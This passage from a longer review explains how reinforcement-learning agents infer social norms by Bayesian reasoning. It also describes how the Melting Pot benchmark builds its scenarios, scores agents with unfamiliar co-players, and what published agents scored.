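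The game combines parts of Melting Pot. Agents eat apples worth 1 point each, and apples grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and the appearance of a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". Combining these features gave 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations that apply under certain conditions, such as an agent that looks like a cleaner having to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. One candidate is an obligation to sanction rule-breakers, so a newcomer could in principle learn enforcement the same way it learns the other rules, but none of the experienced agents held that rule.

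### From an action to a belief

The observer estimates how likely an action is under a candidate rule ν by calculating how the other agent would plan if ν were the only rule. It computes the value Q^ν(s, a) of each action a in state s and assumes that the agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a nearby apple is worth 0.9 to a resident and walking past it is worth 0.1. Without a rule, the observer expects the resident to take the apple 69% of the time. If a rule subtracts 1 from the value of taking it, that value falls to −0.1 and the probability to 45%. Seeing a resident walk past therefore raises the observer's belief in the rule from 5% to about 8.5%.

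That is weak evidence, because with values this close together, under the formula, even a resident who knows the rule would break it nearly half the time. But the observer assumes that all residents share the same rules, so it can combine the evidence from every resident it sees. It also assumes that the residents know the rules for certain, so it doesn't need to guess what each of them believes.

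An exact update would have to consider every combination of the 68 rules, about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead update each rule separately by Bayes' rule:

P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν) · P(ν).

This is a mean-field approximation. If "clean when the river is over 30% dirty" fully explains what the cleaner does, "clean when it is over 40% dirty" should get no extra credit, but both rules gain credit because the agent updates them separately.

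A simpler invented case shows how the evidence accumulates and what sanctions would add. A newcomer assigns a probability of 0.05 to a rule forbidding some act. It assumes that members do the act on 3% of occasions if it is forbidden and 30% if it isn't, and that they sanction half of all violations but 2% of innocent acts. It sees nobody do the act on the first ten occasions, then sees somebody do it on the eleventh.

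| What the newcomer sees | Probability if forbidden | Probability if allowed | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten occasions of restraint | 0.74 | 0.028 | 0.58 |
| Then one act, sanctioned | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.77 |
| Or one act, not sanctioned | 0.015 | 0.294 | 0.07 |

Seeing a member perform the act divides the odds that a rule forbids it by ten, because the act is ten times as likely where it is allowed. Seeing a sanction follow multiplies the odds by 25, so together the two observations multiply them by 2.5. An act that draws no sanction lowers the odds about as much as nine occasions of restraint raise them. People's judgements move in the same directions. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray behind and a pedestrian who drops litter. The participants' belief in a rule fell when they learned of the act and rose again if a bystander objected.

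The newcomer then has to act on uncertain beliefs. In one version, it obeys every rule whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. At a probability of 0.58, it would still do the forbidden act, and it would need 19 occasions to reach the threshold if the members' restraint were its only evidence. In the other version, it samples a set of rules according to its beliefs, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and samples again. It would then obey the rule about 58% of the time. This is riskier when violations have serious consequences, but it lets the agent try rules out.

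In either version, the agent normally plans to collect apples while avoiding prohibited moves. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting apples and plans how to fulfill it, taking obligations in the order they arose.

### What a newcomer learns in 300 steps

In the first experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps with three experienced agents, one in each role, that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran this 13 times. The newcomer learned most of the rules in those 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and error, including those with CNM, need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors inference, because the newcomer began with an accurate model of the game, could see everything, and had the five true rules on its list of candidate rules.

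The newcomer failed to learn one rule, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Its average belief in that rule was still only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the newcomer took the missed payments as evidence that the rule didn't exist.

The newcomer accepted false rules more often than it missed true ones. When the residents followed five rules, the newcomer had accepted 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were true, which implies roughly 13 accepted rules, nine of them false. When the residents followed just one rule, the newcomer found it 57% of the time and only 6% of the rules it accepted were true, which again implies about nine false rules. With five true rules, the share of accepted rules that were true fell as the newcomer watched longer, from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

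Some of the false rules were close to true ones, while others reflected the usual state of the environment. The residents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty, and it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. Such a rule does little harm as long as the river stays clean. If the cleaners fell behind, though, the newcomer would probably stand still just when the group needed help, complying with the local rules but earning a poor return.

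### Replacing the members

A second experiment replaced the members one at a time. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps, and three of them knew the rules at the start. Whenever an agent died, a novice with the same appearance and a belief of 0.05 in every rule took its place.

The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, so that the group lost a member about every eight steps. The obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps. The group forgot all of them, although a single newcomer had learned most of them in 300 steps.

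Part of the reason is that everyone demonstrates a prohibition all the time, while only cleaners demonstrate the cleaner's duty, so a novice cleaner had just one other agent to learn from. The agents in this experiment also redrew their rules every ten steps, and an agent that failed to redraw an obligation abandoned it partway through. An agent that was 80% sure of a 20-step duty had to draw it twice, so it would finish only about 64% of the time. Its neighbours then saw the duty done less often, believed in it less, and did it less themselves. The newcomer in the first experiment used the 0.95 threshold instead, so the two experiments differ in more than turnover. It isn't clear how many obligations would have survived if these agents had used the threshold too.

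### Starting without shared beliefs

In the last experiment, three agents started with no rules and gave each of the 68 candidates a probability of 0.05. They came to agree on some of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan track this with two averages of the agents' beliefs, the ordinary average and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together). If two agents hold a rule at 0.95 and the third at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65, but the geometric mean is only 0.36. The ordinary average climbed gradually, and the geometric mean later rose sharply as the last agents came to believe the rules.

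The agents often agreed on useless rules. In eight of the 13 runs, they adopted a rule against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, and in about six, a rule against moving while facing east. An agent that happened to draw such a rule followed it for 15 steps. The others took its restraint as evidence for the rule and became more likely to draw it themselves. The CNM groups settled on a colour through a similar bandwagon effect, but one driven by punishments.

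This shows that agents can reach agreement when none of them knows the rules at the start. It doesn't test agents who start with opposite convictions, and research on people suggests that such agents can remain divided. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, told some participants that an invented act, "daxing", was harmful and others that it was harmless. Everyone then read that an authority had harshly punished four people for daxing on four successive days. Afterwards the two groups were still 2 points apart on a seven-point scale of how wrong daxing was. They had also come to differ by about 1.7 points in their views of the authority, because those who thought daxing harmless concluded that the punisher didn't care about justice. A third group, unsure about daxing but confident that the authority was fair, ended up agreeing with those who thought it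 wrong.

The same reasoning applies to beams in Melting Pot, where a newcomer can learn less from a shot because not every shot punishes an offence. In the worked example, seeing a sanctioned act raises the newcomer's belief in the rule only if members sanction fewer than 5% of innocent acts. If they sanction half of all acts, whether innocent or guilty, the sanction tells the newcomer nothing, and seeing the act alone lowers the belief from 0.58 to 0.12.

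### A group that is split between two norms

Assuming that everyone shares the same rules makes fast learning possible, but the assumption fails in a group whose members disagree. Suppose that some residents follow the rule in the worked example and the rest don't know it. Leaving sanctions aside, the newcomer eventually becomes certain that the rule binds everyone if more than about 65% of residents follow it, because residents as a whole then do the act on fewer than about 12% of occasions. If a smaller share follows it, the newcomer becomes certain that there is no rule. In a group split evenly between members who forbid red and members who forbid green, the newcomer would conclude that both colours are allowed, and either half might punish it.

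People seem to tolerate more deviance than the worked example allows. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 32 participants watched animations of cartoon characters. When 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the characters moved in straight lines, participants put the probability of a group norm at 0.32, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.85, respectively. With the worked numbers, an even starting belief and sanctions again ignored, that probability would be 0.21 after three occasions of restraint and one violation. The participants evidently expected some members to break a real norm, or thought the characters were unlikely to move in straight lines without one.

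One remedy is to model a group's members or subgroups separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that sorts observed agents into types by their behavior, then infers a constraint for each type. *From partners to populations* (2021) models how people settle on the meanings of words. Its learner has beliefs about each partner as well as the whole population, so one odd partner doesn't overturn what it expects of everyone else. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw sample violations of a made-up rule and used both the statistics and their knowledge of social categories to work out whom the rule covered. A review of norm identification in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats detecting sub-communities as an unsolved problem for artificial agents.

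Even a learner that detects the split may have no existing rule to adopt. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught 1,348 people one of three procedures for choosing parking spaces, then paired them. Partners paid less if they took different spaces of the same colour and much more if they took the same space. These procedures are conventions by the definitions used here, since nobody enforced them. When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't talk, they tended to fall back on a cruder one than either, such as one person always taking the cheapest space, and so lost the turn-taking that had made one of the originals fair. If they could chat halfway through, they mostly kept the elaborate procedures. A learner that only considers rules the group already has would never arrive at the cruder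 compromise.

### A rule that isn't on the list

If the true rule isn't among the candidates an agent considers, the agent will treat evidence for that rule as evidence for candidates that predict similar behavior. For example, suppose a group forbids eating red berries, but a newcomer considers only rules about places. If most red berries grow by the river, the newcomer will conclude that the river bank is off limits. Avoiding the bank will keep it in accidental compliance with the true rule until it finds a red berry somewhere else.

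*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with short Python programs. A language model reads a record of an agent's actions and writes many programs that could have produced them. Bayesian inference then weights the programs by how well they predict the agent's moves, allowing for some random deviation. Across a grid game and a household simulator, this method predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than rival methods, and it matched people at predicting human players. However, each program describes what an agent does but not why, so a program that never picks red berries fits an agent that dislikes them as well as one that obeys a rule. Li and colleagues tested language models as newcomers that had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions.

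### Restraint with another cause

The worked example assumed that members would do the act on 30% of occasions if nothing forbade it. Suppose instead that the berries taste bad, and members would eat them on only 4% of occasions even without a rule. Seeing members leave the berries alone on ten occasions should then raise a newcomer's belief in a rule from 0.05 to about 0.055, but a newcomer that still assumes 30% will reach 0.58. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats this as a general weakness of inferring constraints from behaviour, because the learner tends to forbid everything that the demonstrator happened not to do. Watching the demonstrator at several tasks helps, because someone who never enters the kitchen while doing the laundry will enter it to cook.

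People can mistake advice for a rule as it is passed on. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants that certain berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks and asked them to write what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next participants learned about the berries only from those messages, and so on for four generations. Messages increasingly left out the reason and kept the instruction. Across this and four similar stories, agreement on a six-point scale rose from 3.5 to 4.3 that the act was forbidden, and from 3.2 to 3.8 that Glerks were punished for it.

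A newcomer that mistakes a poison for a taboo will avoid it, which is harmless and may even save the newcomer. But if the newcomer also enforces the rules it infers, it will punish residents who have done nothing wrong.

### Giving up an old rule

None of these experiments moved an agent between groups with different rules. The arithmetic suggests that an agent could adapt quickly if it keeps some doubt about its old rules. If it arrives 95% sure that an old rule applies, then using the worked numbers, one unsanctioned violation lowers that to 49% and a second to 5%, far faster than a policy trained by trial and error could change. But in the 300-step experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the experienced agents a probability of exactly 1 for each of their rules. Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1, so those agents would keep their old rules in any group they joined.

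## How Melting Pot tests agents with new populations

An agent that is certain of its old rules appears to perform well until it joins a group with different ones. Melting Pot tests agents by placing them in such groups. Leibo and colleagues released it in 2021 with 21 games and more than 80 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and 250 tests.

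### How a test is put together

Each test, called a scenario, has two parts. The substrate is the physical game, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules that govern them. The background population is a set of agents that the researchers trained beforehand and kept aside. The agents under test are called the focal population.

Researchers may train the focal population in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They can let agents see their co-players' rewards and observations during training, although agents don't have this information during the test. They are not allowed to train it with the background population. The scenarios are public, so this rule depends on researchers' honesty.

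The test is zero-shot, but the standard agents have a memory that lasts through the episode. So a visitor can react to what it saw a few hundred steps earlier, if it learned to do so in training.

The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the agents under test:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ].

Here cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent fills place i in the game and 0 if a background agent does, m is the number of focal agents, and Rᵢ is the total reward of the agent in place i. The expectation E averages over many episodes, with each agent drawn at random from its own population. If four focal agents earn 90, 100, 100 and 110 points, the score is 100, regardless of what the background agents earn.

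Drawing agents at random penalises groups that rely on specialists. Suppose seven agents learn to play Clean Up together, and only two of them ever clean the river. A scenario that draws four agents from this group, with repeats allowed, will draw no cleaner about 26% of the time, since (5/7)⁴ ≈ 0.26. Similarly, a group in which two of the seven members did all the punishing might have a stable norm when its members train together but no enforcers in about a quarter of its tests.

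### Visitors, residents and copies

In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. Leibo and colleagues say that these scenarios often test whether an agent can observe the conventions and norms of the majority and act accordingly. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the scenarios usually test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar background agents join. Some of the 2021 scenarios have equal numbers of focal and background agents.

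The 2021 suite also has a universalization mode, which uses no background population. It draws one focal agent and fills every place with copies of it, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. A free rider does badly among copies of itself because nobody does the work. The mode is worse at detecting agents that don't enforce norms. If every driver were a copy of Ben, who keeps junctions clear but never honks, the junctions would stay clear and nobody would need to honk. The scenario lists for Melting Pot 2.0 don't include this mode.

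### Making the strangers

Designing a new test by hand is slow, so Leibo and colleagues use reinforcement learning to produce most of the background agents, which they call bots. A designer decides how a bot should behave, then trains it with extra rewards or penalties to produce that behavior. For example, bots that lost points whenever they fired the beam learned not to fire it. Other bots became aggressive without any extra reward because they trained alongside agents that were rewarded for shooting.

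Melting Pot uses "puppets" for behaviour that is too complicated to train with a single reward. A puppet is a network trained to pursue several simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, with the goal switched at random during training. During the test, a short script chooses the goal. One puppet in Clean Up cleans the river only while enough other players are cleaning.

Finally, the designers run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some of which it has never encountered, and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do.

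This procedure can produce bots that appear to cooperate in ways agents rarely learn unaided. In one game, two agents can hold a room full of apples if each guards a different entrance and neither strips the trees. The designers trained bots to behave this way by penalising them for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so each bot stayed on its own side and guarded its own entrance. The bot looks like a trustworthy partner to a visiting agent, but it has only learned to avoid crossing the line.

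### Red visitors among green planters

Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues used, has three scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0. All have 16 players.

| Scenario | Agents under test | Background agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four visitors that prefer red berries | Twelve residents that plant green |
| 1 | Four visitors that prefer red berries | Twelve residents that plant red |
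| 2 | Fourteen residents, most of which prefer red | Two visitors that plant red or green |

(The 2021 paper numbers them differently. Its scenario 1 is the visit to the green planters, and its scenario 0 sends a single green planter to a resident group.)

Agapiou and colleagues write that the visitors in scenario 0 must go along with green, since the residents outnumber them three to one. The growth rule shows why. Suppose that red covers a share x of the field and green covers the rest, and that the visitors eat whatever ripens near them. Compared with an all-green field, green berries ripen at a rate of (1 − x)² and red ones at x². Red berries are worth double to the visitors, so their reward is multiplied by

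(1 − x)² + 2x² = 1 − 2x + 3x².

This is below 1 until red covers two thirds of the field. If the visitors turn a tenth of the field red, they lose about 17% of their reward, and the residents lose slightly more. Four agents are unlikely to turn two thirds of the field red while twelve others keep planting green. Visitors therefore get a lower return in scenario 0 if they stick to red, even if nobody shoots them for it.

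Scenario 1 works as a comparison because the visitors' preference matches the local convention. But visitors would earn more there even if they adapted perfectly in both places, because each berry in an all-red field is worth twice as much to them as one in an all-green field. Visitors that adapt perfectly to planting green could therefore still earn 100 among green planters and 200 among red planters.

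It is less clear whether scenario 0 tests a norm or only a convention. The designers picked its residents from a larger set for their tendency to plant green, not for what they punish. These residents may shoot red planters more than others, shoot whoever competes for their food, or hardly shoot at all. If they don't single out red planters, a visitor that switches to green is following only a convention.

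In scenario 2 the focal agents have to enforce the residents' established colour, and Agapiou and colleagues advise them to sanction the two visitors for planting a different one. The score leaves out the 10 points that a punished visitor loses. Residents that shot every stranger on sight would lose some time, but they would also remove two rivals for the berries. Köster and colleagues' measure of group return in the poisonous-berry game would have included the visitors' losses, because it subtracted every point lost to punishment.

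### Other scenarios with conventions or punishment

Most substrates in the suite involve a convention, and several involve retaliation. These scenarios from Melting Pot 2.0 are the most directly relevant to norms.

| Substrate | Whom the agents under test meet | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | Seven residents that all collect the same one of three equally good colours | Collecting that colour |
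| Bach or Stravinsky | Seven residents that all choose Stravinsky, when the visitor prefers Bach | Choosing Stravinsky |
| Fruit Market | Eleven traders with a going price for apples and bananas | Trading at that price |
| Coins | A partner that retaliates after losing one coin of its own colour | Taking only one's own coins |
| Chicken | Seven residents that each turn hostile for good after a second aggressive move | One aggressive move against each, then none |
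| Clean Up | Four residents that always clean the river | Never cleaning |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Two visitors that strip the apple trees bare | Harvesting with restraint and shooting the visitors if they come close |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A partner that exploits others until one of them retaliates | Retaliating, then cooperating |

The first three test almost nothing except whether a visitor can recognise a convention and join it. Variants make this harder. In some Pure Coordination scenarios, the residents switch to another colour partway through. A related substrate gives the colours values of 1, 2 and 3, and in one of its scenarios all the residents have settled on the colour worth 1, but the visitor should still follow them. In another pair of scenarios, the residents alternate between playing Bach twice and Stravinsky twice, so a visitor has to work out where they are in the cycle.

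Coins has the clearest example of punishment. Each player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2. After a single offence, one bot ignores colours for 100 steps. A harsher bot first spends 50 steps targeting the focal agent's coins, even though it could collect more by taking whichever coins are nearest. This fits the definition of a sanction well because the bot gives up reward to hurt an agent that has wronged it.

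But these punishers respond only to how their partners treat them. In the 2021 versions of Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, an offended bot retaliates against every later partner, even innocent ones, and the whole group's members are soon retaliating against one another. None of the scripted retaliators in these games punishes an agent for wronging somebody else or for breaking a harmless rule. The suite therefore has arbitrary conventions and punishment but seldom combines them. Allelopathic Harvest comes closest, if its residents do enforce their colour.

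In the Chicken scenario in the table, the strategy with the highest return can be far from compliant. An aggressive move against a peaceful resident earns 5 points instead of 3, so a visitor that knew the limit exactly could offend once against each of the seven residents and gain up to 14 points more than one that never offended. A visitor can't know the limit in advance, so testing it is risky, but a visitor that guesses right scores higher.

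### Turning returns into scores

Returns differ enormously between games, so Leibo and colleagues convert them to a common scale. They add two reference agents. One acts at random. The other, the exploiter, gets to do what the protocol forbids everyone else: it trains in the scenario itself, for up to a billion steps, to maximise its own return. The normalised score is

(R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

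where R_worst and R_best are the lowest and highest returns of all the agents compared. Usually the random agent scores 0 and the exploiter scores 1.

This scoring method is misleading when the exploiter performs badly. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that never clean. The exploiter, trained only for its own reward, learns not to clean either, so no apples grow and it does no better than the random agent. The best of the ordinary agents then gets a score of 1, even if it collects very few apples. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which the exploiter initially failed to beat random play, and warn that the scores look too high in such cases. In one game, they replaced the failed exploiters with better ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards among themselves might give a better upper limit in games that need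 cooperation.

A very bad random agent also inflates scores. In Coins, random play earns a large negative return because both players keep taking each other's coins. Suppose it earns −100, players who ignore colours earn about 0, and the best agent earns 20. The players who ignore colours then score about 100/120, or 0.83, even though they never cooperate. In the real results, every algorithm seemed to do well in Coins, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

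The random agent sometimes outperforms trained agents. In one cooking scenario, it beat all of them because they got in the way of the competent bots and it did not.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that replaced the two reference agents with the best and worst of the standard algorithms from Melting Pot 2.0. A score above 1 then means that an entry beat the best of these algorithms, which is easier to interpret but doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The contest also loosened the ban on seeing the strangers in advance. Entrants could study 22 public scenarios, and they received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden ones while they could still adjust their agents. The organisers made the hidden scenarios similar in kind to the public ones, so the final test used new strangers of familiar types.

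Even a perfect exploiter would set the benchmark at the highest possible return, not the best possible compliance with norms. Where free-riding earns the highest return, an exploiter that trains long enough will learn to free-ride, and a visitor that also free-rides will score 1.

### What a good return can hide

In the Clean Up scenario with tireless cleaners, the residents clean the river and don't react if their visitors never help. Agapiou and colleagues point out that cleaning would be wasted effort there, so the scenario penalises visitors that clean. In another scenario, five residents clean as long as enough others do. The visitors only have to help get the cleaning started and can then leave it to the residents. Both are sensible tests of whether an agent can adapt to strangers, but neither can show that an agent would do its share because the group expects it to.

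The same problem affects scenario 0 of Allelopathic Harvest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visitor earns 110 points if it only eats green berries and 90 if it also helps to plant them. If the residents tolerate idlers, the visitor scores higher by only eating. If they punish it three times for idling, it loses 30 points and ends with 80, less than it would have earned by planting. A high score may therefore mean that the visitor followed the local norm or that the residents weren't enforcing one.

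The contest results suggest that this is a practical concern. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, labelled the hidden scenarios by the cooperative abilities they call for, and estimated each entry's abilities from where it scored well. The top entries were more likely than others to do well in scenarios that called for none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. Because these estimates come from returns, they can show that an entry does well where cooperation matters, but not whether it complied with a norm or earned reward another way.

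One response is to choose the scenarios more carefully. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the total return of all players, including the bots, and say they used only scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting social welfare. This makes a good score more likely to reflect cooperation, but their ranking still used focal returns alone, and a visitor can also reach its goals without promoting social welfare.

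### Measurements that would separate them

Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures, both taken from the bots' side. The first is the background population's average return. If visitors plant red in a green group, or eat without planting, the residents should earn less than they would with visitors that join in. The second is how equally the bots share their income:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ⁺),

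where m is now the number of bots and rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, or 0 if that return is negative. Q is 1 if all the bots earn the same and falls to 1/m if one of them earns everything.

The first measure is a useful warning sign, but residents can earn less for several reasons, including that a perfectly obedient visitor finds berries quickly. The second is even weaker evidence about compliance, because an idle visitor may harm all the residents equally. Leibo and colleagues left resident mode out of their analysis of both measures because it has too few bots for a good sample, although it is the mode in which the bots' losses could reveal residents that punish strangers indiscriminately.

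Direct counts of behaviour would be more informative. The substrates already emit a signal whenever a player shoots another player or eats something, so collecting these counts would take little extra work. The table gives invented results for four visitors. A "chance" to shoot means a sanctioning opportunity, as in the record that CNM agents learn from.

| Visitor | Red share of its planting, among green planters | Red share of its planting, among red planters | Shots per 100 chances at green planters, in the green group | Return in the green group |
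|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old habits | 95% | 95% | 20 | 70 |
| Adapts fully | 10% | 95% | 1 | 90 |
| Adapts its planting only | 10% | 95% | 20 | 95 |
| Only eats | No planting | No planting | 1 | 110 |

Comparing the first two columns shows whether a visitor adapts its planting to the group, which neither scenario can show alone. The third column shows which visitors punish residents for obeying the local norm. A full measure of enforcement would also need to count the visitor's shots at agents that plant red or nothing, since a visitor that never fires also never punishes anyone wrongly. Ranking these visitors by return puts them in almost the wrong order.

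Researchers would also need to record whether the visitors' training group in Allelopathic Harvest settled on red or green. A red-preferring agent from a group that settled on green can keep following that convention in scenario 0 but has to unlearn it in scenario 1. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm only three times per substrate, so a good average in scenario 0 could partly reflect which colour those three groups happened to settle on.

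To test whether punishment plays any part, researchers could rerun scenario 0 with the residents' beams switched off. If the visitors stop planting red just as quickly, they are responding to the other planters or the berries rather than avoiding sanctions.

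## What agents score in Melting Pot with unfamiliar co-players

Most published Melting Pot results give agents' returns but not counts of what they planted or whom they shot. These returns show that agents that do well with their training partners often do badly with strangers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any agent adopted the strangers' norms.

### The first results

For the 2021 release, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one with excellent results in single-player tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. An OPRE agent switches between 16 learned ways of behaving, and during training one part of its network also receives its co-players' observations. Each agent trained for a billion steps. Leibo and colleagues did one training run per algorithm in each game, and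 Agapiou and colleagues did three in 2022.

In the 2021 release of Melting Pot, V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In the 2022 release, A3C, improved and renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the ranking changed mainly because A3C gained PopArt, a component V-MPO already had in 2021. PopArt rescales rewards so that the same settings work in games with very different point totals. If a change in reward scaling can move an algorithm from last place to first, the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm plays best with unfamiliar co-players.

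The agents could in principle use their memory to adapt within an episode, but they had few chances to learn how because they trained only with members of their own group. Their success with unfamiliar co-players depended largely on whether the policies they had learned in that group still worked.

In some games the agents scored barely above random play. The 2021 agents never learned Collaborative Cooking even with their own partners, so unfamiliar co-players can't explain that failure. In the 2022 tests, agents scored close to random in Collaborative Cooking, the rock-paper-scissors games and Capture the Flag. In most other games they beat random play but had plenty of room to improve.

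The 2021 results for Bach or Stravinsky include a test in which a visitor joins residents whose convention is either always to choose Bach or always to choose Stravinsky. The visitor does best by making the same choice as the residents. The exploiter in the table is the reference agent that trains in the test itself.

| Agent | Return in training | Among Bach players | Among Stravinsky players |
|---|---|---|---|
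| A3C | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| OPRE | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| V-MPO | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Exploiter | – | 14.9 | 6.5 |

A visitor that worked out the local convention should earn a similar share of the exploiter's return in both groups. A3C agents earned 56% of that return among Bach players and 26% among Stravinsky players, and OPRE agents earned 60% and 20%. V-MPO agents did better among Stravinsky players, earning 35% there and 13% among Bach players. The agents probably brought a habit from their training group and did better where it matched the local convention. This evidence is only suggestive, because each algorithm had a single training run.

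### Agents that share their rewards

Leibo and colleagues also trained "prosocial" versions of the agents, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. With unfamiliar co-players, these versions scored lower on average than the self-interested ones. Agapiou and colleagues found the same in 2022.

One reason is that sharing rewards makes learning harder. An agent that does nothing still receives a reward when its partners work, so it can't easily tell whether its own actions helped. But some prosocial agents learned well and still failed in the tests. In Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial A3C agents earned 10.2 in training, almost as much as the self-interested ones, but only 1.9 when tested among Bach players.

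Leibo and colleagues say such failures happen because prosocial agents learn only how to cooperate, so agents that don't cooperate can exploit them. The results in Commons Harvest: Open, where apples stop growing back in any patch that players strip bare, fit this explanation. Self-interested agents stripped the trees and earned about 16 each, less than the 30 earned by agents acting at random. Prosocial V-MPO agents showed restraint and earned 65.7. When fourteen of them played with two visitors that harvested without restraint, the prosocial agents' return fell to 24.5.

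The residents could have protected the trees by shooting the visitors whenever they came close. But agents that share all rewards have little reason to shoot one another in training, so the residents probably had no practice. They earned more reward when all sixteen players harvested with restraint, but lost most of that benefit when two did not.

Exploitation is a less convincing explanation for Bach or Stravinsky, because residents that always choose Bach don't take advantage of anyone. Perhaps self-interested agents, which want different outcomes, have to learn to watch for signs of what a partner is about to choose. Agents that share every reward don't have that conflict and can settle into a fixed habit.

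Some of the prosocial agents' low scores reflect good behaviour. In one Chicken scenario, every resident plays peacefully, so a visitor earns the most by being aggressive towards all of them. Self-interested A3C agents earned 70.2 there and prosocial ones 26.4. Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial visitors greatly improved the residents' returns in Chicken. The main score excludes those returns, so an agent that declines to exploit the residents scores poorly.

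### Why Clean Up is different

In Clean Up, groups earned more when their agents shared rewards. Groups of self-interested agents never learned to clean the river, so they earned 0.0 in training with all three algorithms. Prosocial agents receive part of the reward from every apple their cleaning produces, and groups of them earned 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO.

This advantage carried over to some tests with unfamiliar co-players. In one test, six of the evaluated agents played with a bot that cleans only while another player is cleaning. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned 250.5, while self-interested ones earned 65.8. The prosocial agents also outscored the exploiter, which earned 160.3 because it had trained only for its own reward.

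Prosocial V-MPO agents scored poorly in other tests. When three free riders joined four of them, the agents' return was only 28.4. It was 13.5 in universalization mode, which fills the game with copies of one agent. The original group had probably divided the work between cleaners and eaters, so copies of a single agent either were bad at eating or had no apples to eat.

Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two of the Commons Harvest games. They conclude that to do well across the whole suite, an agent would have to balance its own interests against the group's depending on the situation.

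### Among the green planters

Allelopathic Harvest is the closest published test of what happens when agents meet a group that follows a different convention and might enforce it. For the 2021 version, the table compares the returns of red-preferring visitors among the green planters with their own group's return in training.

| Algorithm | Own reward: training | Own reward: among green planters | Shared reward: training | Shared reward: among green planters |
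|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 63.8 | 137.5 | 60.4 | 14.0 |
| OPRE | 61.4 | 140.3 | 92.4 | 39.1 |
| V-MPO | 33.1 | 125.5 | 48.5 | 32.8 |

A random agent earned −1.5 among the green planters, and the exploiter earned 161.2. The self-interested visitors scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on the normalised scale, which looks like successful adaptation to a foreign convention.

A simple calculation suggests that A3C and OPRE agents could have earned their scores abroad just by eating what the residents planted. The green residents plant a lot, while self-interested agents in training tend to eat instead. Suppose the field at home stays an even mixture of colours and the field abroad is entirely green. By the same arithmetic as for the CNM groups that settled on blue, a visitor that only eats would then earn 2.25 times as much abroad as at home. That predicts 143.6 for A3C and 138.2 for OPRE, close to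 their actual scores of 137.5 and 140.3. It predicts only 74.5 for V-MPO, whose agents earned far more.

The real field at home was probably not perfectly mixed, and the returns also include penalties from being shot, so the close match is partly luck. Still, A3C and OPRE visitors could have more than doubled their return without planting any green berries. They may have helped with the planting or just eaten what the residents grew. The residents evidently didn't punish them enough to cancel the gain.

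The prosocial visitors' low returns are just as hard to interpret. They may have broken the local norm by continuing to plant red, which slows the growth of the green berries and can attract punishment. Or they may have followed the norm, planting green diligently but eating little, because in training they received a share of what everyone else ate.

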